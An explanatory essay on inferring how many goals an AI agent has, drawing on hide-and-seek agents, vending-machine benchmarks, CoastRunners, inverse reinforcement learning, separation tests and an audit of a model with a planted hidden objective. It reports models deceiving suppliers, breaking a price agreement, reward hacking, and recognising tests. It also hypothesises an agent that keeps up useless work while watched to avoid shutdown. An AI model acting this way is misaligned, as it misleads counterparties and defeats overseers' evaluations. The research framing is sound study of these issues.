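In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and for the first 40 percent the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, each hider got +1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Agents lost points for leaving the play area but gained none for touching a box or a ramp.

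At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building.

After 380 million games in total, the seekers developed another strategy, which the researchers hadn't expected. They learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

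The reward rule stayed the same, but each strategy worked only until the other team learned to beat it, so the best policy kept changing. The surroundings also mattered, because fewer strategies appeared when the researchers made the starting layout less random. They thought agents in this environment would probably never get beyond these six stages.

Most of this variety was spread over hundreds of millions of games. By the end of training, a hider didn't alternate among all six strategies, so that count overstates how varied any one agent was. Still, a single game by then could involve locking ramps and boxes, building a shelter, and dividing these jobs among teammates. Teams of three hiders locked 36 percent more boxes during the preparation time than a hider working alone.

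For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted toward unfamiliarity. They moved the boxes much less when rotation, speed and other details also counted, because they could then find something new without doing much. The reward for novelty therefore led to less interesting behavior than the reward for staying out of sight.

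### Running a vending machine

Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, which started out knowing nothing, language models start with what they have learned from human writing, and researchers can tell them what to pursue. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job was easy, but the models often did worse as time went on. Some forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. Their behavior became narrow because they lost track of the job, not because repetition made money.

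In the second version, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500, runs the business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to manage stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers, and handle failed deliveries and refund requests.

All three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) made money and deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. Opus made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed on. Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

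Models behave in even more varied ways when they compete. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game in which several models ran vending machines side by side and could email one another. They all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to agree not to sell below $2.15, then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus sent Sol an angry email but said it wouldn't report Sol, because the price cut was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the "management" and demanded a penalty.

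Someone who read only these emails might see greed, resentment and a sense of fair play. The instruction to make money explains much of this, including Sol's complaint, since a penalty for Opus would have helped Sol. It doesn't explain as well why Opus decided not to report a rival that had just taken its customers. Opus may have expected no benefit from reporting the rival, or may have been acting out a character with opinions about fairness.

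Andon Labs gave these models the objective of increasing a vending machine's balance after they had been trained on many other things, and nobody had trained them specifically for it. They differ in how they pursue it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 deceived others less than earlier Claude models and also earned less. The next month, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies.

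If money were each model's only goal, these differences would have to come from skill or belief. It seems more likely that training also gave the models other dispositions, such as some reluctance to lie. The wording of the instruction may weaken such dispositions. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model is told to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its balance.

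An agent's beliefs also affect how it behaves. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test it was taking and remembered the paper about it. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and a test question when customers complained. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

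In 2026, other researchers built simulations of online shops, a supermarket and larger vending businesses. One of these projects, *AutoVend* (2026), cautions that final results alone do little to explain why an agent succeeds or fails. They also do little to establish its motives, because an agent could earn a high balance by wanting money or by following instructions well.

### A boat that went in circles

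The best-known case of narrow behavior comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the game's score. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it circled, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

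An agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to do this well by circling in a lagoon, which earned more points than finishing the race. The game had a whole course with rivals and obstacles, but the reward gave the agent no reason to leave the lagoon. This is evidence that the choice of reward matters.

The boat stayed in the lagoon because the targets there came back at full value. Suppose a boat that finishes the course hits 30 targets worth 100 points each, for a total of 3,000. If a target lost half its value every time the boat hit it, the three targets in the lagoon could never yield more than 600 points in total, so an agent that wanted only points would have to leave the lagoon to earn more.

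DeepMind (2020) explains the mistake as a problem with rewards that designers give along the way to help an agent learn. Such rewards can change the best policy unless they have a particular form. In the simplest version, each location gets a number for how far along the course it is, and the boat is paid for the change in that number:

extra reward = progress after the step − progress before it.

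A boat that goes in a circle returns to where it started, so its extra rewards add up to zero. The marathon runner's loop disappeared for the same reason, once she lost as much by slipping back as she gained by improving.

### Fewer different answers

Training can make language models narrower in a less obvious way. If a developer scores replies one at a time, the model gets the highest average score by always giving the highest-scoring reply, even if others are nearly as good.

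To limit this, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. With a common form of this penalty, the best new probabilities are proportional to

old probability × e^(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model tells three jokes with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the jokes score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. With β at 0.1, the new probabilities are about 91, 7 and 2 percent. The raters like all three jokes, but users will now hear mostly the first.

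In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models trained to imitate good answers with models that had also gone through reinforcement learning based on human preferences. The second group gave much less varied answers to the same prompt. On some measures, their answers to different prompts were also more alike.

Rewarding a model for correct answers can also narrow the range of problems it can solve. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more with very many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time, and training raises this to 90 percent for one and lowers it to zero for the other. Its success rate on a single attempt rises from 10 to 45 percent. But with 100 attempts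 at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained one could solve only one.

A model that always tells the same joke may still write code, translate letters and comfort people, because different requests call for different replies. Diversity measurements mostly track how much a model's answers to the same request vary, and a drop in that kind of variety is weak evidence of how many goals the model has.

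Scoring a model on whether any of several attempts succeeds can make variety useful. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that one method will solve a problem and a 40 percent chance that only another will. A model with one attempt should always use the first method, but a model with two should try both, which raises its chance of success from 60 to 100 percent. The only objective in both cases is to solve the problem.

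### When one objective leads to varied behavior

The varied cases differ from the narrow ones mainly in whether an agent can keep succeeding by doing the same thing.

| Case | Does repeating one act keep paying? | Do others respond? | Does success require different inputs? | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Only until the other team adapts | Yes | Yes, such as boxes and teammates | Varied |
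| Vending machine | No, because stock runs out | Yes | Yes, such as stock, customers and supplies | Varied |
| CoastRunners | Yes | Not enough to stop the boat | No | Narrow |
| One reply, scored alone | Yes | No | No | Narrow for a given request |

An action that has worked can stop working when opponents adapt to it. Silver and colleagues expect a reward-maximizing agent to bluff, hide information and sometimes act at random when others are learning from what it does, as a good poker player would.

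The need for different inputs has a similar effect, as the paperclip maker showed when it divided its time. A vending machine with good prices earns nothing if it has no drinks to sell. Once an agent has set good prices, it has to find a supplier and then refill the machine to earn more.

Longer tasks usually lead to more varied behavior, because more things go wrong or run out. Someone looking after a full vending machine for an afternoon could set the prices and wait, but over a year she would have to deal with late deliveries and rival sellers. Length alone isn't enough, though, since the CoastRunners boat could circle for a year if the targets kept coming back.

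A short deadline can even favor doing almost nothing. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Andon Labs gave each of three models five real businesses, with $1,000 per business, and told them to make a profit. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, losing an average of $89 per business and making no sales. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a business that sold funeral programs made two sales but lost $503. However, Astra may not have planned to win by doing little, because it also refused to accept some websites' terms of service.

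These conditions determine whether the best policy is varied, but an agent may never find it. Hide-and-seek agents took hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing, and training never succeeded when the researchers used much smaller batches of experience for each update. A language model can negotiate from its first email because its training data included many negotiations. Prior knowledge can therefore make behavior more varied without adding to an agent's goals.

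### Whether the agents wanted their reward

None of this shows that the agents wanted the reward their training used. As with the robot that learned to grab trash, a hider could have acquired a tendency to lock ramps without wanting to stay out of sight. A later test by Baker and colleagues fits this possibility. They retrained hide-and-seek agents to build a shelter around a cylinder, and these agents learned slightly more slowly than networks that had never built anything. The researchers think the agents' skills were hard to separate from the original game and hard to reuse. The slower learning would be surprising if the agents had a general ability to work out how to build whatever a goal required, though retraining may have disrupted such an ability.

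Programs that search for ways to achieve an explicit objective provide clearer evidence. A traditional chess engine works like the short program for perfect chess, except that it looks only some moves ahead and estimates its chance of winning from each position it reaches. If a programmer reversed these estimates, the engine would play to lose without any further training.

An ordinary chess engine may protect its queen for 30 moves and then sacrifice it to force checkmate. Both behaviors come from one goal, because the program uses that goal to choose every move.

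AlphaZero also searches, though it learned to evaluate positions through training. Silver and colleagues mention that it plays safe when it is ahead in Go. Suppose one move gives it a 90 percent chance of winning, usually by 20 points, and another gives it a 95 percent chance, usually by half a point. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so the moves are worth 0.8 and 0.9 on average, and it should choose the second. It is still playing only to win. Its programmers know this because they wrote the objective into the search, whereas nobody wrote a language model's goals into its network in a readable form.

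## Whether behavior can reveal how many goals an agent has

Observers have to judge a language model's goals mainly by what it does. But they could record an agent's varied behavior for years without learning whether it has one goal or several, then learn a good deal from how it responds to a single change in its circumstances.

### A twin with four goals

The paperclip maker spent 40 of its 100 hours on steel, 30 on energy, 20 on research and 10 on trust, because that division makes the most paperclips. Imagine a twin that has no interest in paperclips. It values steel, energy, research and trust for their own sakes, and its utility is

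utility = 0.4 log S + 0.3 log E + 0.2 log R + 0.1 log T.

Because of the logarithms, each extra hour on an activity adds less to the twin's utility than the one before. The twin also does best by spending 40, 30, 20 and 10 hours, because its utility is the logarithm of the paperclip maker's output, and the hours that maximize the output also maximize its logarithm.

The two agents will also respond in the same way to most changes. If each has only 60 hours, both split them 24, 18, 12 and 6. If somebody delivers free steel, both spend less time on steel. If energy becomes twice as hard to get, both still give it 30 percent of their time. An observer could watch thousands of weeks like these and have no more reason to think an agent has one goal than to think it has four.

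Gambles would distinguish these particular agents. Suppose each can swap its 100 hours for a coin toss between 50 hours and 150. The paperclip maker is indifferent because its output is proportional to its hours. The twin refuses because losing 50 hours would reduce its utility more than gaining 50 would increase it. But the choice shows only how quickly extra amounts lose their value for the agent. An agent that wanted only paperclips, and whose utility was the logarithm of their number, would also refuse the toss, and all its choices here would match the twin's.

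### Separating a means from its end

Now suppose research stops helping production, perhaps because nobody can improve the factory's design further, and both agents know this. The paperclip maker stops doing research and divides that time among the other three activities in their old proportions. The twin carries on as before, because it never did research for the sake of paperclips.

| | Steel | Energy | Research | Trust |
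|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, before | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Paperclip maker, after | 50 | 37.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Twin, after | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

A separation test is an experiment in which a means stops serving the suspected goal, to see whether the agent still pursues that means. A retired farmer's chickens are in effect such a test if he keeps them even though they lose money.

A separation test concerns one suspected goal at a time. If an agent keeps doing research when research no longer helps it make paperclips, it wasn't doing research only for paperclips. It could still be doing everything for some other single goal, such as a reputation for running a great industrial laboratory, which the experimenter would need another test to rule out.

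An experimenter can also leave the means alone and guarantee the end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention this way. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, but not if the insurer were going to pay him regardless. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

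An agent's reasons are harder to identify from its behavior when it has several. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single reason would be enough to make her give. If two are enough, she will still give when the third outcome is guaranteed, even though it was among her reasons. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make another action just as good for her.

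Researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In standard training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers later put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the far right. It had apparently learned to reach the end of the level, but its behavior in training could not have distinguished that goal from wanting the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went to wherever the coin was.

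### How much an observation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference between watching and testing. It multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to what happened:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | one goal) / P(observation | many goals).

Suppose an observer thinks a capable agent in a complicated world is equally likely to have one goal or many, and that it would behave richly with a probability of 0.95 if it had one and 0.98 if it had many. After seeing the agent behave richly, the observer should lower the probability that it has one goal from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.98), or about 49 percent.

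The observer then runs the separation test. An agent that wanted only paperclips might continue its research with probability 0.1, perhaps by mistake, and an agent with many goals with probability 0.8. If the observer starts with a 50 percent probability that the agent has only one goal, that probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11 percent, if the agent continues. If the agent stops, it rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent.

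These probabilities are invented, and people who disagree about them will reach different conclusions. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the probabilities. Rich behavior, however impressive, is weak evidence here because both hypotheses predict it. Ten independent observations of rich behavior would lower the probability that the agent has one goal to 42 percent, but the observations aren't independent, because an agent that can negotiate, console and joke on Monday can also do so on Tuesday, whatever its goals are.

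The starting odds matter too. Someone who was 90 percent confident that the agent had a single goal would still be 53 percent confident after seeing it continue its research.

### What unlimited observation could settle

The twin raises the question of whether the available observations, even in unlimited quantity, could single out one hypothesis about an agent's goals. This is a question of identifiability, and computer scientists have studied it in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behavior.

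Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that would make a given policy the best one. A reward R fits a policy π if, in every situation s and for every alternative action a,

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a),

where Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows π afterward. These inequalities exclude many rewards but usually leave a large set that fits. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because an agent that wants nothing loses nothing by what it does.

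In Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, and the path sometimes runs through square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent may have to choose between the two squares. Suppose that reaching x takes 11 steps and reaching y takes 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.8, the value of y to the agent must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of the value of x.

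Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could design any environment would need only a few to work out how much an agent values each situation. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of situations until the best and worst are known. The agent then chooses between getting each remaining situation for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds of the gamble reveals how much the situation is worth to the agent. Many of these choices can go into the same environment, so for 100 situations, about two dozen environments would give every value to within a thousandth of the range. When they used a single maze, the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points, when the most valuable square was worth 10.

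Behavior in just two environments can be enough to identify a reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that choose somewhat at random but favor better actions. If two such agents have the same reward and face suitably different environments, knowing exactly how both behave determines the reward, except for an added constant that doesn't affect their choices.

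So behavior can in principle reveal an agent's goals, if someone varies the agent's circumstances in the right ways. But these proofs assume that the agent has a reward and pursues it well, in a way the observer already understands.

### When nobody knows how rational the agent is

A man who says he wants to save money but spends it all may be weak-willed, or he may not really want to save. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behavior as the product of a reward and a "planner", which turns the agent's wants into actions and includes all its biases and mistakes. They show that any reward fits any behavior, given the right planner. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can also specify odd behavior there.

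An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. But some very strange explanations are also very simple. Here are four that fit the paperclip maker perfectly:

- It wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule, which happens to be the policy we observe.
- It wants, at each moment, to do exactly what it is doing.
- It hates doing exactly what it is doing and always picks the action it likes least.
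- It wants as few paperclips as possible and always picks the worst plan for achieving this.

Describing any of the first three takes only slightly longer than describing the behavior itself. The last puts a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner from the ordinary explanation, so it is about as simple. We therefore can't determine whether an agent loves paperclips or hates them by choosing the simplest explanation.

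Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for humans, the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the strange ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. For an agent that plans almost perfectly, the sensible explanation may be about as short as any other.

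People understand one another's wants at least sometimes, so they must be relying on something besides observation and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call this "normative assumptions", meaning shared beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonable behavior. One such assumption is that people aren't perfectly wrong about how to get what they want. This assumption is worth keeping for AI, since a capable agent that reliably gets paperclips is unlikely to be trying to avoid them. More detailed assumptions are less secure, because we know much less about how a language model makes mistakes than about how a tired or frightened person does.

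The observer also chooses what counts as one goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that behavioral measures depend on how researchers have defined goals and agents. For example, an observer could count winning a tennis match and winning it in under an hour as one goal or two. An observer could even say that the twin wants one thing, a good balance of steel, energy, research and trust. The separation test would still show that the twin doesn't do research for the sake of paperclips, which is usually more useful to know than how many goals it has.

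### When nobody knows what the agent believes

An agent's response to a new situation depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far an observer can predict that response if the agent understands its old environment perfectly and always does what it expects to work best.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and whose goal is for patients to recover. It knows from training how often each treatment works and how recovery correlates with blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use it on patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs two accounts of the disease that agree about everything in the training data. In the first, B will cure 80 percent of the new patients and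 A 20 percent; in the second, B will cure 40 percent and A 80 percent. The AI has the same goal either way, but it will choose B if it believes the first account and A if it believes the second.

An observer can conclude from the training data only that the AI expects B's cure rate to be between 40 points lower and 80 points higher than A's. Data from more environments can narrow this range. If the AI learns that something about the patients has changed but not what, its past behavior doesn't rule out any decision.

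These limits apply even when the observer knows what the agent wants. Suppose instead that the AI has its own idea of health, and that at least 90 percent of patients who are healthy by the hospital's measurements are also healthy by the AI's standard. The range then widens to between 64 points lower and 82 points higher. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the hospital's, any preference between the treatments is possible.

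In a separation test, an agent that wants only paperclips will continue its research if it believes that research still helps. The experimenter therefore has to make clear to the agent how the factory has changed, not just that it has, and find some way to check that the agent has understood.

### Mistaking means for ends

Observers can also infer goals that an agent doesn't have. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant tries to work out why. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues' warning about rewarding the means to a goal applies here in a more precise form.

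A common way to learn what people want is to ask them to choose between short sequences of events and assume they choose the one they enjoy more. But people also consider what each sequence will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when people choose this way, the method can score each situation by its whole expected future instead of by what people value in the situation itself. Unlimited data doesn't correct this mistake. An observer who applied the same method to the paperclip maker would conclude that it likes steel for its own sake, so its apparent variety of goals would come from the observer's assumptions.

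Even a small mistake of this kind can do great harm. Suppose Alice can gain 100 points only about once every 102 steps, and the gain has to follow a step that loses her 1 point. Taking every opportunity earns her about 0.97 points per step. An assistant that mistakenly counts the losing step as a gain of 5 points would maximize its own tally by repeating that step forever, losing Alice 1 point each time.

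Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a score learned from human judgments climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The human judges presumably favored climbing because they expected the agent to go on and get the key.

### What training can tell an observer

Knowing how an agent was trained often isn't enough to tell how many goals it has. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research explain why in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. To predict which motives an AI will have, they work out what each possible motive would make it do, then how much those actions would help that motive keep its influence once developers deploy the AI.

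A motive can succeed in this way whether it aims at reward, at things that lead to reward, or at something the AI can bring about only by keeping its influence. The coding agent described earlier could therefore score equally well with one goal or with the right mixture of several, so we can't tell from its reward which it has.

Other considerations might make some of these motives more likely than others. One general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of separate motives. But a coding agent can follow an impulse to close an open bracket much faster than it can work out how closing it will affect its reward.

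Turner's example of mazes and sonnets suggested that varied training favors a general interest in scoring well over a mixture of narrow motives. This effect would be weak if developers used only a few scoring methods, because the agent could have a separate motive for each. Current models also don't earn the highest possible reward, and much of their behavior still reflects what they learned from text before reinforcement learning began.

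An observer who knows how an AI was trained can therefore choose better starting odds for the Bayesian calculation. Moving the odds much further requires a situation in which the motives would lead to different actions.

(Mallen and Shlegeris accept that one can describe any AI at all as a collection of motives, each of which favors whatever the AI in fact does in some situation. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that wants to do exactly what it is doing. A description like that fits everything and predicts nothing new.)

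### Offering people an easy way out

Psychologists have long asked whether people's varied acts of kindness all serve one goal. According to psychological egoism, people ultimately want only their own benefit and help others as a means to it. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, describe the alternative as a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit someone else.

Watching a person suffer is unpleasant, so an egoist might help in order to stop feeling bad. Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981), in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?*, tested this by giving some people another way to stop feeling bad. In the study, 44 female students each watched a young woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take the remaining shocks in her place. The researchers led some students to feel strong empathy for Elaine, for example by making her seem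 similar to them. They also let some students stop watching if they didn't help, and told others that they would have to keep watching.

If the students wanted only to relieve their own distress, an easy escape should have made all of them less likely to help. Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023) reports that among students who felt little empathy, just over 60 percent helped when escape was difficult, but only 18 percent did when it was easy. Among those who felt strong empathy, 91 percent helped when escape was easy.

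The groups were small. The percentages fit groups of 11, so 91 percent was probably 10 students. Even so, chance doesn't easily explain the difference, which is good evidence that the high-empathy students weren't helping just to escape an unpleasant sight.

The Elaine experiment is weaker evidence for altruism in general, because leaving the room doesn't remove every selfish reason to help. A student who walked out might have felt guilty afterward, or missed the pleasure of seeing Elaine relieved. The researchers had to test each possibility separately. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) compared people who expected to hear whether the woman they helped had got better with people who knew they would never find out. If people helped in order to share her joy, the second group should have been less willing to help. The results didn't fit that explanation.

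The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues later proposed another possible selfish goal. People who feel empathy for somebody may also feel that they and the other person are partly one, so that helping her is not entirely selfless. It is hard to see how letting people leave could test this, since they would still have the feeling after they left. Batson's experiments are much stronger evidence against particular selfish goals than against the idea that there is some selfish goal.

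### Spoiling the reward

Animal researchers have a related method called outcome devaluation. They keep the link between an action and its result, make the result unattractive, and see whether the animal still performs the action. For the paperclip maker, this would mean somehow removing its desire for paperclips and checking whether it still fetched steel.

In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported experiments with rats and two kinds of food pellet. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other kind for free. The researchers then taught some rats to dislike the earned pellets and others to dislike the free ones, by giving them lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate that kind. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced no food, so they couldn't learn during the test what a press would now bring. The rats that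 disliked the earned pellets pressed less than those that disliked the free ones. The drug had made both groups sick, so sickness alone doesn't explain the difference. The rats seem to have been pressing to get a particular food.

A year later, Adams varied the amount of training. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less once their food had become repellent. After 500, they pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good, because pressing had changed from a means of getting food into a habit.

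This result fits the example of the factory robot that gradually stopped checking whether steel was useful. It also makes it harder to say whether an agent has one goal or many. The well-trained rats weren't pressing the lever to get food they wanted, but it would be odd to say that they valued lever-pressing for its own sake. They had a learned drive, and we can't determine from a separation test alone whether such a drive should count as another goal.

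### How a separation test can mislead

An experimenter can try to distinguish a habit from a goal by making the activity difficult in an unfamiliar way. Suppose the paperclip factory moves its laboratory across town. An agent that values research will look for the new building, while an agent acting out of habit will go to the old one. Without such a check, the possibility of habit makes continued research considerably weaker evidence of many goals. If an agent that wanted only paperclips had a 50 percent chance of continuing its research out of habit, and an agent with many goals still had an 80 percent chance of continuing, then continued research would lower the probability of a single goal only from 50 to 38 percent.

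Slow learning can have the same effect. Suppose the paperclip maker estimates the usefulness of research from its average effect over the past ten months. After five useless months, its estimate of the exponent for research has fallen only from 0.2 to 0.1, so it still spends about 11 of every 100 hours on research. After ten months, it spends none. The twin spends 20 hours throughout. An experimenter could easily confuse the two in the first month, but could tell them apart by following the trend. The paperclip maker might also reasonably keep doing a little research to check whether it had become useful again.

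An experiment can also change more than the experimenter intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused, probably because the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. But their definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once he already knew how.

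The hardest case is an agent that knows it is taking a test. If the paperclip maker expects its owners to shut down any machine that cares only about paperclips, it has a reason to continue its useless research while they watch. Spending 20 of its 100 hours on research would reduce its output by about 16 percent. If the test lasted a week, it would lose little more than a day's production, which is small compared with what it could make in years of further work.

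Some agents' behavior would still reveal their goals. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that wants reward on its present task will accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. An AI that wants lasting influence will refuse, as a well-behaved one would. The influence-seeking AI might still fail other tests if it couldn't reliably tell them from real opportunities.

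Developers can make this problem worse if they keep retraining a model until it passes a test. The retraining may teach the model a new drive to behave well in tests, or make it better at recognizing them. In either case, developers learn less from the same experiment each time they run it.

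## What tests of current models show about their goals

The simplest way to study a language model's values is to list the ones it expresses in conversation. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) did this at Anthropic with a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Claude from eight days in February 2025. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations in which Claude's replies relied mostly on judgment instead of facts, and used a Claude model to label the values shown in each one.

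The labels covered 3,307 different values, including helpfulness, filial piety and "architectural clarity". Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in about 23 percent of the conversations, and transparency in 17 percent. But three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04 percent of the time.

The count of 3,307 values depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the labels. They also grouped the same values into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5. "Patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" could be counted as three values or one, and Claude's behavior would be the same either way, so the count doesn't mean that Claude has 3,307 terminal goals.

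The labels also don't show whether Claude values something as a means or as an end. Huang and colleagues count anything normative that appears to influence a reply as a value. They say they judge this from Claude's responses and make no claim about what is inside the model. Claude might give thorough answers because it values thoroughness, or because thorough answers are more helpful. Someone who applied the same method to the paperclip maker's letters would count punctuality, thrift and neighborliness as values.

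A bigger problem is that the method credited Claude with a value whenever Claude helped a user pursue it. Helping someone plan a reunion would count as valuing family harmony, and helping someone fix a slow spreadsheet would count as valuing efficiency. A model whose only goal was to please its users would therefore be credited with a very long list of values, because users want very different things.

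The study is better evidence against the idea that the variety is mostly noise. Claude brought up healthy boundaries unusually often when people asked about relationships, and human agency when they asked about the ethics of technology. "Historical accuracy" and controversial historical events appeared together about 25 standard deviations more often than if they were unrelated. The labeling may explain some of this, since a model reading a conversation about history may be more likely to find "historical accuracy" in it. Claude's values vary with the situation, which is consistent with either many motives or one goal that calls for different replies to different people.

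### Fifty-two quirks with one explanation

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), published a month earlier, shows how one aim can look like dozens of unrelated preferences. The researchers gave a version of Claude a hidden objective. They began by training it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the models that grade replies during training. One supposed bias was to rate recipes higher if they included chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish.

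The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases. It began to act on the other five as well, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. An aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly would explain all 52 behaviors. In most respects the model still behaved like an ordinary assistant, and a user who noticed the odd recipes might have thought that it liked chocolate, though that wouldn't explain the five new behaviors.

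Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its training data and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and all three found the hidden objective. Between them, they examined features inside the network, tried to provoke revealing replies and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

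One team's failure is too little evidence to conclude that conversation alone can't expose a hidden objective. The team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which it needed more.

The audit supports the view that a single aim can produce many kinds of behavior, because it shows this happening in a language model. But the researchers built this model for the experiment, so the audit doesn't show how often this happens unintentionally.

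### When the grader and the users disagree

Ordinary training might produce a similar aim by accident, because a model that works out what its grader rewards can score well on almost any task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this aim in OpenAI's o3, using four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) from a run that developed o3's abilities and included no safety training.

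One separation test changes the model's beliefs but not the grader's real preferences. The model comes to believe that the grader wants one thing and its users or developers want another.

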